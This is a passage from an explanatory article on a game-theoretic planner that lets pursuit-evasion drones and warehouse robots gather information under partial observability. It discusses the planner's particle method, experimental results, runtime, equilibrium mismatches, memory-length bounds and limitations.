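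### Why a player can't simply use its own observations

In its basic form, step 5 ignores what the player has really seen, because the same particles also determine the simulated opponent's plan. If a pursuer that had just spotted the evader in the north-east removed all the particles that put the evader elsewhere, the simulated evader would plan only against pursuers that knew where it was. The real evader does not know what the pursuer saw. A poker program makes the same mistake if it searches only the hand it holds.

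Ignoring real observations also causes problems. With only 1,000 particles, none may resemble the real situation, so the policy is trained little on the observations the player has actually made. If the opponent doesn't follow the computed policy, the particles may also become less and less like the real situation, because observations aren't used to correct them.

As a compromise, Krusniak and colleagues give each particle a 10% chance at each step of receiving the player's real observation instead of a simulated one. The planner then reweights the particle by how likely that observation would be if the particle were correct. Particles that don't match the camera's observation lose influence, while the others continue to represent what the opponent might expect.

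This draw happens at every step, so after six steps about 47% of the particles (1 − 0.9⁶) contain at least one of the last six real observations, but only one in a million contains all six. The policy therefore almost never trains on the exact history the player has experienced and has to generalize from similar ones.

### Results in tag and the warehouse

The researchers compared the planner with a passive version of itself in three drone games. In ordinary tag, the evader is slightly faster than the pursuer, but both receive a penalty for leaving a circular area. Tag chain has two pursuers and two evaders in a cycle, where each evader flees from the pursuer that is chasing the other evader. Hide-and-seek adds round obstacles that block movement and the cameras' view.

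The table shows average costs over 20 games of 20 steps each, with standard errors. Lower costs are better for the player named. In tag and hide-and-seek, the evader's cost is the negative of the pursuer's, so the evader does better when the pursuer's cost is high.

| Game and measure | Both sides passive | Only pursuers active | Only evaders active | Both sides active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: pursuer's cost | 12.58 ± 1.44 | 9.97 ± 1.19 | 13.97 ± 1.92 | 12.98 ± 1.18 |
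| Tag chain: pursuers' cost | 17.68 ± 1.39 | 16.79 ± 1.43 | 15.79 ± 1.23 | 15.71 ± 1.26 |
| Tag chain: evaders' cost | −25.91 ± 1.54 | −25.12 ± 1.57 | −27.48 ± 1.39 | −27.29 ± 1.41 |
| Hide-and-seek: pursuer's cost | 19.62 ± 1.33 | 17.93 ± 1.34 | 18.91 ± 1.25 | 16.75 ± 1.34 |

In tag, active information gathering helped whichever side used it. It lowered the pursuer's cost from 12.58 to 9.97 against a passive evader, and the cost rose to 12.98 when the evader was active too. Krusniak and colleagues report that several of their differences are statistically significant, particularly in tag and the warehouse game. That may be too strong for tag, where the largest difference is about 1.8 standard errors if the games are independent, just short of the usual two-sided threshold. In tag chain and hide-and-seek, no difference exceeds about 1.2 standard errors. The overall pattern is more encouraging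 than any single result, because the active version did better in ten of the 12 comparisons.

The two exceptions both involve the evader in hide-and-seek, which did worse when it planned to gather information. The pursuer's cost fell from 19.62 to 18.91 when the pursuer was passive, and from 17.93 to 16.75 when it was active. Krusniak and colleagues suggest in the full paper that good hiding depends on more than six past observations, so planning around such a short memory only makes the optimization harder. In a shorter version, they suggest instead that this evader has little reason to gather information. The differences could also plausibly be due to chance, because both are well under one standard error.

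The fourth game takes place in a warehouse with two robots. An older robot always heads for the nearest task, and a newer one has to work around it. The newer robot learns the older one's position from a station, and the readings get noisier as either robot moves away from the station. In one simulated plan, the newer robot drives to the station to locate the older one, then chooses the task further from the older robot to avoid a collision.

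Over 70 trials per version, active information gathering lowered the newer robot's cost from −0.02 ± 0.34 to −1.76 ± 0.54. This difference is about 2.7 standard errors, the clearest result in the paper. But the older robot doesn't respond to the newer one, so this is close to a planning problem for a single robot. The result is therefore good evidence that the planner can gather useful information, but much weaker evidence that it can beat an opponent.

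Some of the settings may have made active planning look less useful than it is. The researchers used only ten particles per step and stopped each calculation after 100 gradient steps, although the active version usually takes longer to converge. In separate tests of the warehouse game, the planner quickly settled on plans that ignored the value of information when batches were small. The newer robot's cost was 0.326 with two particles, 0.227 with 15, 0.067 with 100 and 0.001 with 630.

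### Seventeen seconds per decision

Each gradient step in tag took an average of 0.085 seconds per player. The planner has to compute both players' policies, so 100 steps take 0.085 × 100 × 2 = 17 seconds. Updating the two players at the same time could reduce this to 8.5 seconds. The same calculation gives about 12 seconds per decision in the warehouse, 23 in hide-and-seek and 89 in tag chain, which has four players.

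At 17 seconds per decision, one drone needs almost six minutes to plan a 20-step game. To make ten decisions per second, as the drone in the landing game does, the planner would have to be 170 times faster. Krusniak and colleagues say the method isn't yet real-time, but they think real-time planning is within reach because their code isn't optimized for speed and doesn't yet use graphics processors.

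Planning fewer steps ahead would save time but produce worse plans. Increasing the planning horizon from one step to six lowered the average cost from 0.60 to −0.20 and raised the time to converge from 4.4 to 16.4 seconds. A seventh step brought no clear improvement. In theory, the computation could grow exponentially with the horizon, because the number of possible futures does, but it grew much more slowly in these tests.

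### When two planners choose different equilibria

The results in the table assume that both players found the same equilibrium, but drones that plan separately may find different ones. In one simulated game, the pursuer's solution had the evader turn right at the boundary, but the evader had found a different solution and turned left. The pursuer's particles went right, so the pursuer chased the evader in the wrong direction.

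This shouldn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game if both solutions are true equilibria, because a strategy from any equilibrium guarantees the same value. But the planner uses gradients, so it may find a solution that small changes can't improve but a large change could. It also replans from particles generated on the assumption that the opponent has followed the computed policy. Poker researchers call this unsafe solving, and the drone planner has no gadget game to protect it.

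When players' interests partly overlap, following different equilibria can harm them, even if each is a true equilibrium. At a crossroads, for example, in one equilibrium the first car goes while the second waits, and in another the reverse happens. If each car follows the equilibrium that favours it, both will go. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) tested this in simulated driving, where each car chose the equilibrium it preferred and replanned at every step. The cars collided in almost all scenarios, although they could see one another's current positions.

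To deal with mismatches, Krusniak and colleagues solve the game several times at each step and apply each solution to a different group of particles. Some particles may then show the evader turning left and others right. If the camera shows the evader on the left, the particles that went right lose weight, and the pursuer's estimate recovers. In 100-step games of tag, both players did better and estimated the opponent's position more accurately when they used more solutions. More solutions require more computation, and four would take about 68 seconds per decision.

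This corrects a drone's belief about where its opponent is, but it doesn't help the drone choose an equilibrium that matches its opponent's. The drone always acts on the first solution it finds. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had already tried to solve this problem in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020). Their robot computes many equilibria, compares them with how people nearby are moving, and follows the one that fits best. In simulations, this made its predictions more accurate and improved the outcome for everyone. The method assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot sees everybody's position perfectly. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) finds several equilibria more efficiently than starting a solver from many random points.

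Robots on the same team can solve this more easily by sharing their policies in advance, as Qiu and colleagues assume, but an opponent has no reason to share its own.

### When a short memory is enough

The drones' policies use only the last six observations. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives conditions under which discarding older information does little harm. The games have H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and are assumed to satisfy filter stability. This means that if two histories lead to different beliefs, each new step with the same actions and observations reduces the difference by at least a fraction ρ.

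Under this condition, an equilibrium computed for the game with an m-step memory is also an approximate equilibrium of the full game. No player can gain more than

8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

by deviating, even with a strategy that remembers everything. The error shrinks quickly as the memory gets longer, but it starts from a large number. In a 20-step game, where the total reward is at most 20, a six-step memory with ρ = 0.5 gives a bound of 100, which is no guarantee at all. Reducing the bound below 2 would take 12 steps of memory. With only six, ρ would have to be about 0.77, so each step would need to remove more than three quarters of any disagreement.

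*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* has a similar result for games that never end. In its example, all the players receive a noisy public signal about a state that changes randomly. The bound is 10rαᵐ/(1 − δ)², where r is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, α measures how slowly old information fades, m is the memory length in steps, and δ is the discount factor. If r = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the bound is about 15.6 for a six-step memory and about 1 for a ten-step memory. With these values, no player can earn more than 10 in total.

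These theorems don't cover the tag game. They apply to finite sets of states, actions and observations, and filter stability normally requires random movement and noisy observations, whereas the drones in tag move without random disturbances. If two beliefs place the evader at different points, the same manoeuvre moves both points equally, so the disagreement remains. The infinite-game result also requires beliefs that don't depend on strategy, but a belief about an unseen drone does.

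Short memories can also work because recent observations may be so informative that older ones add little. Two clear sightings in a row show a drone's position and approximate velocity, so a pursuer in open tag usually loses little by forgetting the rest. In hide-and-seek, however, an evader can stay behind an obstacle for more than six steps, and the last sighting then drops out of the policy's six-step memory when it is most useful. The particles may retain some of that information, because a real observation continues to affect their weights after it has left the policy's memory.

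### Predictable plans and missing opponents

The planner computes only pure strategies, so an opponent with the same software and information might be able to predict its moves. Krusniak and colleagues justify this simplification by saying that mixed strategies often bring only minor improvements, but in discussing limitations they call the ability to create uncertainty on purpose "quite consequential" in games where players gather information. An evader that randomly turns left or right at the boundary is harder to intercept than one that always turns left. Some pursuit games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In those games, the gradient steps may keep circling, as they do in the biased pennies game.

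The planner also needs a complete model of the game, including the other players' cost functions, cameras and possible starting positions. A warehouse operator might be able to provide this for its own robots, but a drone chasing an unknown aircraft would have to rely on guesses. The experiments don't test how much a wrong guess would matter.

Nobody has measured the planner's exploitability. The drone experiments compare it only with its passive version, so they measure the benefit of planning to look but not how well the planner would do against a stronger opponent. One could test this by training an opponent to beat it, as Sokota and colleagues did for their search method. At 17 seconds per decision, a million decisions by the planner would take about 197 days, so the test would first require much faster code.

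A match against a policy trained in advance would be more practical. *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (2025) trains pursuers against evaders with different levels of strategic reasoning. During play, a classifier estimates which kind of evader the pursuers face and selects the matching response. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies how a player should switch between such responses as a game develops. These programs do most of their computing before the game begins, so a match would give some idea of how much playing strength the drone planner loses by having no prior training.
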